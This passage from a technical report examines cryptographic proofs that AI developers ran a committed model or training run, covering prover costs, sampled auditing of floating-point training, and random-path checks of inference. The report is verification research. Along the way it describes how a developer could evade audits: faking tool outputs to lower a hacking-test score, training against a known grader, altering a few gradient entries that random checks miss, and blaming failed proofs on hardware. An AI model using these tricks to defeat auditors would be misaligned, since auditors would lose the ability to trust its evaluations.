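A simple rule can grade multiple-choice answers, but essays and computer programs often need another model to grade them. If the auditor sees the answers, it can run the grader itself, so the developer only has to prove that the committed model produced the answers.

When the answers must stay secret, the grader has to run inside the proof. Each item then needs a second proof of inference, and F has to check that the grader read the same answer that the first model wrote. VRMaaS, a system for proving reward-model scores, takes 50 to 206 seconds per answer for graders of 1 to 8 billion weights. At that rate, 10,000 answers would take about 6 to 24 days on one prover. FlashProve's speeds suggest that a newer design could be much faster.

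A developer that knows the grader in advance can train its model to write phrases that the grader scores highly. The auditor can apply commit-then-challenge here too, revealing the grader only after the developer has committed to its weights. If the grader is inaccurate, the proven score will still include all its mistakes.

### Agents and tools

In an agent task, the model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input, perhaps hundreds of times. A proof of inference shows that the model produced each command from a particular input, but not that the results in that input came from running the commands. A developer that wanted a low score on a hacking test could tell the model that every command had failed and still produce valid proofs of its replies.

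The simplest solution is for the auditor to run the computer that executes the model's commands. The developer sends each command, the auditor returns the result, and both keep a log. Afterwards the developer proves that the committed model would have written exactly those commands, given the results in the log and the auditor's random seed. Since the log only grows, one forward pass over the finished text can check all the commands together, as long as the text fits in the model's context window. If the developer runs the tools itself, it also has to prove that they ran correctly. A zkVM, a proof system for ordinary programs, can do this for a calculator or a small test suite, but it cannot prove what a live website would have returned.

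Length is a harder problem. Agent logs can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and FlashProve stops at 1,024. Part of the work grows with the square of the length, because a language model compares every token with all the earlier ones. Liang and colleagues estimate that for 512 tokens, softmax over these comparisons takes 56 to 64% of the proving time, or about 25 seconds for the fastest of the smaller models. A text of 16,384 tokens is 32 times as long and involves 1,024 times as many comparisons, so at the same rate this part would take about seven hours.

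At least one company says it can already prove texts of this length quickly. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable announced a rate of 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with a text of about 16,000 tokens. As of 12 August, outsiders could not rerun the test, and the company had not said which proof system it used.

The length limit also affects one of Anthropic's suggested uses for FlashProve, proving that a search found nothing. Before releasing new code, a developer might prove that a certain model spent at least a million tokens searching the code for security flaws and found none. At 39.1 reply tokens per second, the proofs would take about seven GPU-hours. But with the current window, the search would consist of nearly 3,000 short attempts, all of which could miss a flaw that takes long reasoning to find. The developer could also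 leave out attempts that found a flaw, unless the auditor had fixed the number of attempts and the seed for each one beforehand.

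## What the prover must pay to certify a frontier training run

At FlashProve's speed, proving a hidden model's score on 10,000 test items takes about 26 GPU-hours. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 4.6 million times as much arithmetic as running such a test on it. The developer would have to prove every update, because a single unproved one would let it swap in any weights.

### Where the cost comes from

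The Llama run contained about 1.9 × 10²⁵ multiplications. If the developer wrote one constraint for each, a 16-core server running Nova at a million constraints per second would need about 600 billion years to fold them. Sumcheck avoids most of this work because the prover's work grows with the number of matrix entries, not the number of multiplications. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 69 billion multiplications, but the two matrices and their product have only 50 million entries in total.

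The work on each entry is still slow, because the numbers in a proof can be 256 bits long, while AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. A GPU's integer circuits handle 32 bits at a time, so long multiplication of two 256-bit numbers takes 64 smaller multiplications, and the result must then be reduced modulo the prime. Xia and colleagues point out that until very recently provers did not use tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in training.

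Better protocols can remove much of this work. Because the weights in a fixed-point model are small numbers, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, can replace about four field multiplications per matrix entry with roughly one addition. This makes proofs of matrix multiplication nearly ten times faster. Earlier systems used hundreds or thousands of equations for each division, square root or exponential, while zkGPT uses one range check or table lookup. Rounding also needs range checks, which became the next bottleneck, so zkGPT merges neighboring rounding steps. It proves a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, 185 times faster than the earlier system ZKML.

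The prover also has to commit to the intermediate values, which include the output of every layer and, in training, the gradients. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based system that took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to 268 million numbers and prove a claim about them. A single layer of Llama 3.1 405B has about 3 billion weights, about 11 times as many.

Intermediate values account for more of the proving time as the batch grows. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a model with 7 billion weights, lengthening the text from 64 to 2,048 tokens raised the proving time from 38 to 253 seconds. Proving values of the fixed weights against their commitment took about 11.5 seconds at both lengths, while doing the same for intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds. If Meta had trained Llama in a million updates, each would have processed about 16 million tokens, so proving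 work that depends only on the number of weights would be a small part of the total.

Pre-training requires a new commitment after every update. FlashProve takes 39 minutes on one H100 to commit to 400 billion weights, so a million such commitments would take 650,000 GPU-hours. In training, more precise weights and the optimizer's averages take up about 20 times as much space, which would raise the total to roughly 13 million GPU-hours. The training would take about 26 million GPU-hours if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. On this rough estimate, the commitments would take about half as much GPU time as the training, but proving the arithmetic would take far more.

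Memory can stop a proof from running. Xia and colleagues found that proving a fine-tuning update for a model with 13 billion weights used 56 gigabytes of GPU memory, too much for a 40-gigabyte card. On an 80-gigabyte card, the proof took 327 seconds. In the cases they could measure, moving data took at most 8% of proving time.

IVC reduces only the prover's memory use. It also adds recursion overhead, which is negligible for Nova but not for every proof system. Xia and colleagues needed 12 to 47 seconds to check one VeriLoRA proof, although Liao and colleagues had reported less than 4. If proving that check took 1,000 times as long as running it, recursion would add 3 to 13 hours to an update that takes a few minutes to prove. A chain of proofs therefore needs a verifier designed, like Kaizen's, to run inside another proof.

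### Three extrapolations

Nobody has proved a frontier training run, so any estimate of the cost has to extrapolate from something smaller.

At Kaizen's published speed of 882 seconds per update for an image network with 10 million weights, proving a million updates would take about 28 years on the machine used in the test. Llama 3.1 405B has 40,000 times as many weights and was trained on far larger batches, so the estimate mainly indicates how slow chained proofs were in 2024.

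A second extrapolation assumes an overhead of about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the prevailing estimate for training and attribute it to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At that overhead, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion, more than the United States economy produces in a year.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote the figure of 500,000 without its derivation. Comparing Kaizen with ordinary training on a GPU gives a similar number. If the images were 32 pixels square, one of Kaizen's updates involved about 15 billion operations, which take 1.5 milliseconds on a GPU that sustains 10 trillion per second. Kaizen took 882 seconds, about 600,000 times as long. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that 500,000 was a reasonable estimate for the chained proofs that existed in 2025.

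It also matched earlier opinion. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights for inspectors to examine later. He also considered cryptographic proofs, but judged that they "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" such as long series of updates to models with billions of weights. At the time, no one had published a proof of training for a deep network. Since then, researchers have proved single updates for models with billions of weights, but not long series of them.

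Those single updates have a much lower overhead than 500,000. VeriLoRA's overhead is about 1,000 by its developers' figures, but Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 for a model with 7 billion weights. The 11,100 figure implies that an A100 performs the update on 2,048 tokens in 23 milliseconds, but updating the whole model would take about 180 milliseconds even at the chip's peak speed. Xia and colleagues may have timed only part of the model, so 1,000 is probably closer to the truth.

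The third extrapolation uses FlashProve's overhead for inference, which is 70 to 95 times. If a developer could prove training at the same overhead, certifying the 100-million-dollar run would cost 7 to 9.5 billion dollars. Nobody has shown that training can be proved at that overhead. Precision is a bigger problem than the backward pass, which adds matrix multiplications to the training and the proof alike. FlashProve handles a model with 4-bit weights, but a training update often changes a weight by a fraction too small for 4 bits to record, and more precise numbers need larger lookup tables or more range checks. A training proof would also have to cover the optimizer, commit to new weights and link proofs together, none of which FlashProve does.

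| Overhead | Where it comes from | Cost of proving a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | estimate for training attributed to Baker and colleagues | $50 trillion |
| 5,000–11,100 | fine-tuning updates, measured by Xia and colleagues | $500 billion–1.1 trillion |
| about 1,000 | fine-tuning updates, reported for VeriLoRA | $100 billion |
| 70–95 | inference with FlashProve | $7–9.5 billion |

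All the costs in the table are extrapolations. Results from 2026 show that 500,000 is far too high an estimate of the overhead for a forward pass with the best current prover, and it is probably too high for training as well. But no one has measured the overhead of proving full pre-training with a modern system, so there is no firm number to replace it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design with an overhead of a few percent, roughly five orders of magnitude below the estimate they attribute to Baker and colleagues. The two figures cover different work. The few percent includes the extra work during training, such as hashing intermediate values, but not the work of generating the proofs. The developer would also prove only the updates that an auditor picks at random, so the design does not show that proving every update now takes little compute.

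### Delay and storage

A developer with unlimited money would still have to wait for the proofs. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each of 16,384 chips, the Llama run would take about 67 days, or 5.8 seconds per update. If proving takes 70 times as much computation as training, the same chips would need nearly seven minutes to prove each update and 13 years to prove them all. The developer would have retired the model long before the proof was finished, so a rule that required the proof before release would effectively ban the release.

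At that overhead, the developer would need about 1.1 million more GPUs to keep pace with training. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. At an overhead of 1,000, the developer would need 16 million more GPUs, and at 500,000, about 8 billion.

A developer would find it hard to use 1.1 million GPUs in a simple chain, because all of them would have to prove the same update in under six seconds before starting the next. In a tree, the developer could divide them into 70 groups, each as large as the training cluster, and assign each new update to a free group. Each proof would be ready about seven minutes after its update, and merging the proofs would take a little longer.

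In both arrangements, the prover needs the weights and optimizer averages from the start of every update. For a model with 405 billion weights, these take up about 4 terabytes per update. A tree that runs seven minutes behind training would have about 70 updates in progress, so the prover would need to store around 280 terabytes. That should be manageable, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe 81 terabytes, enough for the weights from 100 updates, as modest for a frontier cluster.

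If the prover falls months or years behind, the backlog grows toward 4 exabytes (4 million terabytes) for the full run. Saving only every thousandth state would reduce this to 4 petabytes, but the prover would have to rerun the updates in between.

The intermediate values inside an update take up even more space. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token in each layer with 16,384 numbers. Storing only these numbers for a batch of 16 million tokens, at two bytes each, would take about 64 terabytes. Xia and colleagues describe a system for fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights that saves the values between blocks of layers, and it needs 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. In pre-training, the developer would almost certainly recompute these values when proving the update. Recomputing everything costs about as much as training the model again. Another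 100 million dollars adds little to a bill of 7 billion, but it means full proving could not be done for a few percent of the training budget, even if the proofs themselves were free.

### How far the overhead could fall

Between February and November 2026, the reported overhead for inference fell from the thousands to below 100. Hardware could reduce it further. TensorZKP, a prover that runs its field arithmetic on tensor cores, is reportedly 36 times faster than a conventional GPU prover. Custom proof chips are reportedly up to about 2,750 times faster than ordinary processors, though the highest figure is for sumcheck alone. ZK-DeepSeek currently runs on ordinary processors, and Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster. FlashProve and VeriLoRA already run on GPUs, so they have had that gain.

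Speeding up one part of a prover often does little to speed up the whole. Xia and colleagues describe a system that made sumcheck eight times faster but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because commitments then took up most of the time. When they made four engineering changes to zkLLM, proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed, only three had been tested on neural networks, all of them image networks, and none of the 20 was built specifically for lookups.

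Smaller fields and faster commitments help too. In a test on one block of a language model, Xia and colleagues replaced elliptic-curve commitments and a 254-bit field with hash-based commitments and a 31-bit field. Proving time fell by about a third, but the proof became seven times larger. Developers could also train models in integers that a proof system can use directly, so the prover would not have to recompute the model in a finite field. That step took up to 44% of the proving time in the zkLLM tests, so removing it would speed up proving by less than a factor of two.

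AI systems may speed up the design of new protocols. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, which builds proof systems, used Claude to write machine-checked proofs about its own protocols. The work exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics. Succinct had claimed a stronger form of zero knowledge than one protocol had. Quicker checking lets designers try bolder ideas safely, but this experiment did not make a prover faster.

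A rough calculation shows how efficient full proving would have to become. In a layer 16,384 numbers wide, training performs about 16,384 multiplications and additions on each intermediate number. An A100's tensor cores can do that work in the time its integer circuits take to execute about 2,000 instructions, at the speed Xia and colleagues measured. For proving to take no more GPU time than training, the prover would have to handle each intermediate number in about 2,000 instructions, including its share of commitments and lookups. For an overhead of 5%, it would have about 100 instructions, too few for one multiplication in a 256-bit field. A prover that used small fields or tensor cores might manage it, so this calculation doesn't rule out low-overhead proofs of training.

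If the next generation of chips doubles the speed of low-precision training but not of field arithmetic, the overhead doubles even though the prover is no slower. Frontier runs are also growing. At FlashProve's overhead, a billion-dollar run would cost 70 to 95 billion dollars to prove.

A run of fixed size, such as 10²⁵ operations, should become cheaper to prove as hardware improves. But Baker and colleagues warn that more efficient algorithms produce more capability from the same compute, so a fixed limit cannot hold back dangerous capabilities indefinitely. By the time a run of that size is cheap to prove, an auditor may learn less about the risk from the proof.

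### What a developer could afford

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the overhead must be a single-digit percentage of the training cost, and that even doubling the cost would be too much. This seems right for a company in a commercial race, since a rival that skipped the proofs could spend the same money on a run twice as large. States that badly wanted an arms-control agreement might accept a doubling. Neither companies nor states are likely to accept an overhead of 70 times the training cost, and reducing that to 5% would take a further 1,400-fold improvement.

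Proving a fine-tuning run may already be affordable, because the job is much smaller. At the 327 seconds per update that Xia and colleagues measured for VeriLoRA, proving 1,000 single-text updates of a model with 13 billion weights would take about 91 GPU-hours. That is about $180 at $2 an hour, plus the cost of a one-time commitment to the frozen weights. If each update used 64 texts and the cost rose in proportion, the total would be about $11,600. For a model with 405 billion weights, proportional scaling gives about $360,000, and 1,000 GPUs could finish in about eight days. This is another extrapolation, and it applies only to LoRA. A frontier developer could pay that much to prove, for example, that it had trained a customer's version of the model only on an approved dataset. The proof would not cover how the developer produced the original weights.

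For pre-training, a budget of 5% would cover proofs for only about 700 of the million updates. Even if proving an update cost just 70 times as much as computing it, each proof for the 100-million-dollar run would cost about 7,000 dollars, and the budget would be 5 million dollars. The developer would have to leave the other updates unproved and let the auditor choose which 700 to check.

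## Proving random samples of a floating-point training run

If the developer can prove only a few hundred updates out of a million, the auditor can choose them at random. Each proof then has to match what the chips computed during training. Chips train models in floating-point arithmetic, but most of the proof systems described so far cover a fixed-point copy of the computation.

### Rounding and the order of addition

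A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of leading binary digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that sets its size. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps eight binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only even numbers from there to 512. Suppose a chip adds 256, 1 and 1, rounding to BF16 each time:

```
(256 + 1) + 1  =  256 + 1  =  256      (257 rounds to 256)
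256 + (1 + 1)  =  256 + 2  =  258
```

Adding 256, 1 and 1 in a large enough finite field gives 258 in either order. Chips usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, where rounding first loses an added 1 at 16,777,216, instead of at 256 as in bfloat16.

In a large model, a single entry of a matrix product can be a sum of 16,384 products, which a GPU splits among many circuits. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) traced what changes the order of addition, which affects rounding. Usually the software picks the order by a fixed rule that depends on the chip type, software version and batch size, so the same settings give the same bits every time. The order varied randomly only in code where groups of threads race to add their results to the same place in memory. Cankaya also wrote a CPU emulator that predicts every bit of a model's intermediate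 values on several NVIDIA GPUs. A proof can therefore reproduce the rounding if the prover knows the order of addition.

For a test score, the developer can avoid the mismatch by serving the fixed-point model, but a training claim is about where one particular set of weights came from. Changing a single bit of one weight completely changes the hash of the weights, so a fixed-point proof that started from the committed initial weights would almost certainly end at a different hash from that of the model the developer trained. Training in integers from the start would solve this, since integer sums are the same in any order, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model that was fully pre-trained in 8-bit integers.

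### Making training repeatable

To prove an update after the fact, the developer has to rerun it and get exactly the same bits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost of this on eight H100 GPUs, training a Llama model with 7 billion weights:

| Text length (tokens) | Ordinary update | Repeatable update | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
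| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the extra time goes into the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. On its own, that operation takes 23 to 82% longer in repeatable mode, and the slowdown grows with text length.

The test did not cover tensor parallelism, in which the GPUs in one machine split each matrix multiplication and add up their partial results. NVIDIA's fast method for adding them does not give repeatable results for messages above 128 megabytes, and the repeatable settings reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this could make each update take 6 to 10% longer. They expect much of the delay to overlap with other work and propose custom communication code to remove the rest, but they have not measured either in a full run.

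Even a repeatable program gives a different answer when the hardware fails. Large clusters suffer about one silent error, such as a flipped bit, in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 of them. If an error changed a value that the developer had hashed, an honest rerun would not match the published hash. With 1,000 such errors spread over a million updates, an auditor who sampled 700 updates would have about an even chance of finding at least one. The auditor therefore cannot treat every failed proof as fraud, and a dishonest developer could blame a failed proof on hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems, including how to distinguish hardware errors from fraud.

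### The proposal, step by step

Sampling is not a new idea in this field. VeriML and zkMLaaS, two earlier systems for outsourced training, also prove randomly selected iterations in response to challenges, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply it to frontier pre-training in native floating-point arithmetic. Their protocol works roughly like this:

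1. Before training, the developer publishes its commitment to the private specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The specification lists every operation in an update, along with the number format, the order of additions, the random seeds and the rule for choosing batches. The auditor picks a secret random seed of its own and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The auditor names some random documents in the committed dataset. The developer runs one update on them from the initial weights and proves that it followed the specification. This is the opening proof, which shows that the specification describes a program the developer can really run.
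3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every update. The developer publishes the resulting Merkle roots in a hash chain.
4. Meanwhile, a device on the cables between the machines makes its own hashes of the network traffic.
5. The auditor signs the last link of the chain, so that nobody can alter the record, and only then reveals its seed. The seed determines which updates, layers and matrix entries the developer has to prove.
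6. The developer reloads the weights for each chosen update, reruns it, and proves in a zkVM that the values follow the specification and match both the published hashes and the network record.
7. Recursive proofs merge the results into a single file of about 200 kilobytes.

The order of steps 3 and 5 matters, as in commit-then-challenge testing, because a developer that knew the seed in advance could limit its cheating to updates that the auditor would not check.

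Step 4 includes the network record because the developer produces all the other evidence and could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place on the cluster. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the recording device. A weaker version uses programmable network cards that many clusters already have, but the auditor must trust their firmware. Neither version captures traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. Someone also has to work out which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model, because NVIDIA's communication library has no stable public format. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put this mapping on the critical path of their project.

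The developer also has to keep enough data to answer the challenges. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow storage for the weights from the last 100 updates, which at 5.8 seconds per update cover less than ten minutes of training. To sample from the whole run, the developer would need saved checkpoints from which it could replay any update exactly. Alternatively, the auditor could freeze the record every few minutes, reveal a separate seed for that window, and let the developer delete everything the seed did not select. A developer that cannot produce a selected update fails the audit, because if the auditor drew a replacement instead, the developer could avoid proving an update by deleting its data.

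### A compute limit on a sampled run

Each proof also carries a running count of operations, with a limit declared before training. But when most updates have no proof, nothing connects the count at one sampled update with the count at the next. The auditor then has to work out the total from the number of operations per update, which the specification fixes, and the number of updates in the network record.

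Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a few cheap checks can do much to verify this claim. If the model was wider than declared, its Merkle tree has a different shape, and opening one weight reveals the difference. If the developer trained on twice as much data as it had committed to, half of the updates used undeclared documents, and seven random checks of the inputs would find one with over 99% probability. Catching 10% extra data with the same confidence would take 49 checks. They estimate that a full audit of the compute total would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

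### Floating-point arithmetic inside a proof

The zkVM does not repeat the training. The developer's GPUs do that, and a short public program inside the zkVM checks selected results with a ready-made circuit for each kind of operation. To check a floating-point multiplication, the circuit splits each number into whole-number parts. For example, 12 × 2.5 becomes:

```
12 = (192/128) × 2³            2.5 = (160/128) × 2¹
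192 × 160 = 30,720             3 + 1 = 4
(30,720/16,384) × 2⁴ = 30
```

Further constraints align the product with the running total, add the two and round the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. Simple functions of one BF16 number need only about 15, because a lookup table with 65,536 entries covers every possible input.

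The circuit must also round exactly as the chip does, and the estimate may be based on the wrong rounding rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that the chip adds products one at a time and rounds each total to the nearest permitted value. In Cankaya's model of the A100, the chip's matrix units line up eight products with the running total, cut off the digits outside a 26-bit window, and add what is left as whole numbers. A proof system that used the one-at-a-time rule would reject honest training runs on that chip. The A100's rule might take fewer constraints, since eight products share one rounding step, but engineers would have to write and test a circuit for every type of chip.

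Floating-point rounding also rules out sumcheck, the shortcut that makes other proofs fast. Sumcheck relies on every entry of a matrix product being an exact sum. Rounding changes the entries slightly, so an exact check rejects them even when the chip worked perfectly. Without a shortcut, proving a single matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, on a text of 2,048 tokens, would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints.

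*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact comparison in each round with a comparison up to a tolerance, so the prover and verifier can both work in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The verifier is likely to reject a large error in the claimed sum but may accept one close to the tolerance. But errors can shrink during the protocol. In a simplified version of the paper's theorem, the smallest error that the verifier is sure to catch at least half the time grows exponentially with the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomial. For a sum of 16,384 products, rounds times degree is 28, and 2²⁸ is about 270 million, so the proof might need far more precise arithmetic than the training did. A cheating prover can also reduce its error a little in each round, which weakens the version without a live auditor.

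Bitan and colleagues leave its use in complete proof systems to future work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that a similar approach could make their proofs take 10 to 100 times less computation. Such a proof would show only that a result is nearly right, so a developer might be able to steer the training with many small errors, each within the tolerance.

### How much a sample catches

In the meantime, the zkVM checks a random selection of entries from each matrix product. If a fraction p of the entries is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching the developer is:

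```
P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues choose k = 4,605 checks. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. But a matrix with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns has 33.6 million entries, and if the developer changes only ten of them, these checks detect the change about once in 730 attempts.

A developer can change what a model learns by falsifying so few gradient entries that a random check would probably miss them. At the end of the model, the gradient for each token is a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers are the predicted probabilities, except that 1 is subtracted from the entry for the token that really came next. A developer can make the model learn a different next token by altering two entries in that list. In a batch of 2,048 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,256, it could change everything the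 batch teaches by altering 4,096 of 263 million entries. A random check of 4,605 entries would catch this about 7% of the time. Checks of every later operation would pass, because each operation correctly processes the false values it receives. The auditor can catch the change by always checking the entry for the declared next token, but only if it has anticipated this trick. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that the protection against deviations below 1% is supported by an argument from several overlapping defenses, not by a theorem.

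The same formula applies to whole updates. Suppose proving an update costs 100 times as much as computing it, and the developer spends 1% of the cost of the run on proofs. It can then prove 100 updates out of a million. If it falsified 1% of the updates, the auditor catches it with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A budget of 5% at 70 times the cost, as in the earlier estimate, buys about 700 proofs:

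| Updates proved, out of a million | 10,000 false updates | 1,000 false updates | 100 false updates | 1 false update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 700 | 99.9% | 50% | 6.8% | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% | 63% | 1% |

These figures assume that a proof always exposes a false update if the auditor picks it. If the proof checks only a sample of entries, the chances of catching a false update are lower.

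Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer that cheats throughout the run, for instance by using a different dataset, but bad at catching one that cheats only once. A developer could replace all the weights in a single false update, and 700 proofs would miss it 99.93% of the time. It would still need a source for the replacement weights, probably an undeclared run.

### Measured and estimated costs

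Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the extra work during training at 2 to 10% of the cost of the run, but only part of that figure comes from measurement:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable training | 1.6–8.2% | measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | estimate for an optimized program that does not exist yet |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | about 90 | estimate |
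| Proving speed | 1 million constraints per second per GPU | assumption, possibly optimistic |
| Proofs for a $100 million run | about $326,000 | estimate from the two rows above |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months from June 2026 | estimate |

The estimate for the proofs is the least reliable. A proof of one update of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, even if it checked only 4,605 entries in most matrix products. At the assumed speed, 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours to generate it, at a cost of about $14,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that sampling entries reduces the work by a factor of about 82,000, but the layer sizes in their calculation imply a factor of less than 10,000.

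The calculation also assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. If Meta trained the model in a million updates, each batch had about 16 million tokens. Every entry in a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so checking 4,605 entries of each gradient would take about 220 times as many constraints and cost about $3 million per update. The auditor could also check only a few random portions of each batch, which would bring the price back down but add another way to miss a false value.

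The $326,000 would pay for a mixture of checks on a run of 100,000 updates: 10,000 single operations, 500 passes through one layer, 100 chains of six layers and ten complete updates. If a developer falsified 1% of the updates, the ten complete checks would have less than a 10% chance of catching it. About 100 of the 10,000 single-operation checks would fall on false updates. But each update contains roughly 2,600 matrix multiplications, and if only one is false in each false update, there is less than a 4% chance that any of those 100 checks tests a false multiplication. The plan works much better if the false updates are false throughout, or if the auditor can guess which operation would be false. Proving 1,000 complete updates would reduce the chance of missing the fraud to about 1 in 23,000, but would cost $14 million even with the small batch.

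All of this covers pre-training at a single site for dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. It would need to be extended to cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centers.

### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call a proof of backpropagation, the method that computes gradients, their riskiest milestone. If it hit a fundamental obstacle, they would have to redesign the protocol. At one point they write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with at least a million weights.

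That claim is wrong as worded. In 2024, Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved complete updates, including the backward pass, of an image network with 10 million weights. Sun and colleagues had already done the same for a network of that size, but without linking the updates to each other. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues themselves credit Sun's system with handling models of tens of millions of weights. Elsewhere they make the narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic, which none of these results contradicts.

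The earlier proofs show that the backward pass is not an obstacle in itself, but proving it without sumcheck, at 90 constraints per multiplication, remains unsolved. This looks manageable for the small demonstration proposed, a transformer with a million weights. A text of 128 tokens would involve about 380 million multiplications in the forward and backward passes, or 35 billion constraints. At the proposal's assumed speed, one GPU could prove every multiplication, not just a sample, in under ten hours. A failure at that size would more likely come from a mismatch with the chip's rounding than from the amount of work.

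### What full IVC would add

The recursion in this design merges the proofs of the sampled updates into one file, but it doesn't link every update to the next. Full IVC makes a single false update among a million as hard to hide as a million false ones, while a sample shows only that widespread cheating is unlikely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their guarantee "detection-grade", and it works best when the developer has a lot to lose from getting caught.

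A sampled proof is also less convincing to outsiders, who have to trust that the auditor did not leak its random seed to the developer. Public randomness would remove that doubt, as it does when a lottery selects test items.

IVC alone would not remove all the sampling. If the proof of each update still checked only 4,605 entries per matrix, the chain would cover every update but leave some of the numbers in each one unchecked. Checking every number in every update would require an exact proof of floating-point matrix multiplication that takes little compute, which nobody has developed.

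### Sampling a model's answers

Sampling can make even an enormous proving overhead tolerable for inference. Suppose the operator of a data center has promised to run only an approved model and uses 0.1% of its computing for proofs. If proving a token takes a million times as much computation as generating it, the operator can prove one token in a billion. The auditor picks those tokens at random after the operator has committed to all of its output. On average, the operator could insert about a billion unapproved tokens, or a few gigabytes, before the auditor caught one. That may not matter much at a site that produces trillions of tokens. But sampling at this rate would not help verify a test score, because the auditor would probably not pick a single token from a test of 10,000 answers.

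Proving a sampled token takes more computation when the context is long. A model can generate each new token quickly because it reuses stored values from the earlier ones, but a proof has to show that those values are correct. After 10,000 tokens, proving the next one requires proving the computation for all 10,000 as well, and the same budget then covers only one token in 10 trillion.

Newer systems largely avoid this problem. Xia and colleagues describe provers that, like FlashProve, handle a whole generated sequence at once. If proving a token takes 100 times as much computing as generating it, slightly more than FlashProve's overhead, an operator that spent 0.1% of its computing on proofs could prove about one token in 100,000.

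### Opening random paths through a model

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that samples inside a single forward pass and needs no proof of the arithmetic. The provider commits to the model's weights in advance and, for each answer, to every intermediate value (activation) that the model computed. The checker then picks one number at random from the output. The provider opens the commitments to that number, all the values that fed into it and the weights that connect them, and the checker recalculates it. The checker then picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the process until it reaches the original question.

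Checking isolated values from random layers works less well than checking a complete path. When two versions of a model process the same text, their early layers often produce nearly the same values and the differences appear later, so a random check in an early layer would probably pass. A complete path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the input, which the provider cannot change.

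On a desktop GPU, committing to the activations of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds. A full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same machine, nearly 70,000 times as long. The opened values take 12 milliseconds to check but total about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the zkLLM proof.

This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues show that the test detects a provider that secretly runs a different model. They compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version, and the activations differed measurably along every path they tested. Their attempts to forge activations for the right model also failed. But a provider that is free to invent any output could alter a single value in a layer. If the layer is 4,096 values wide, one random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change. A 50% chance would require about 2,800 paths and nearly 10 gigabytes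 of opened values. Full protection for language models remains an open problem.

A more basic objection for a developer with secret weights is that the protocol is not zero-knowledge. Each path reveals roughly 1.7 megabytes of compressed weights, and the whole model takes up about 14 gigabytes. If the paths seldom overlapped, several thousand audits could expose most of the weights.

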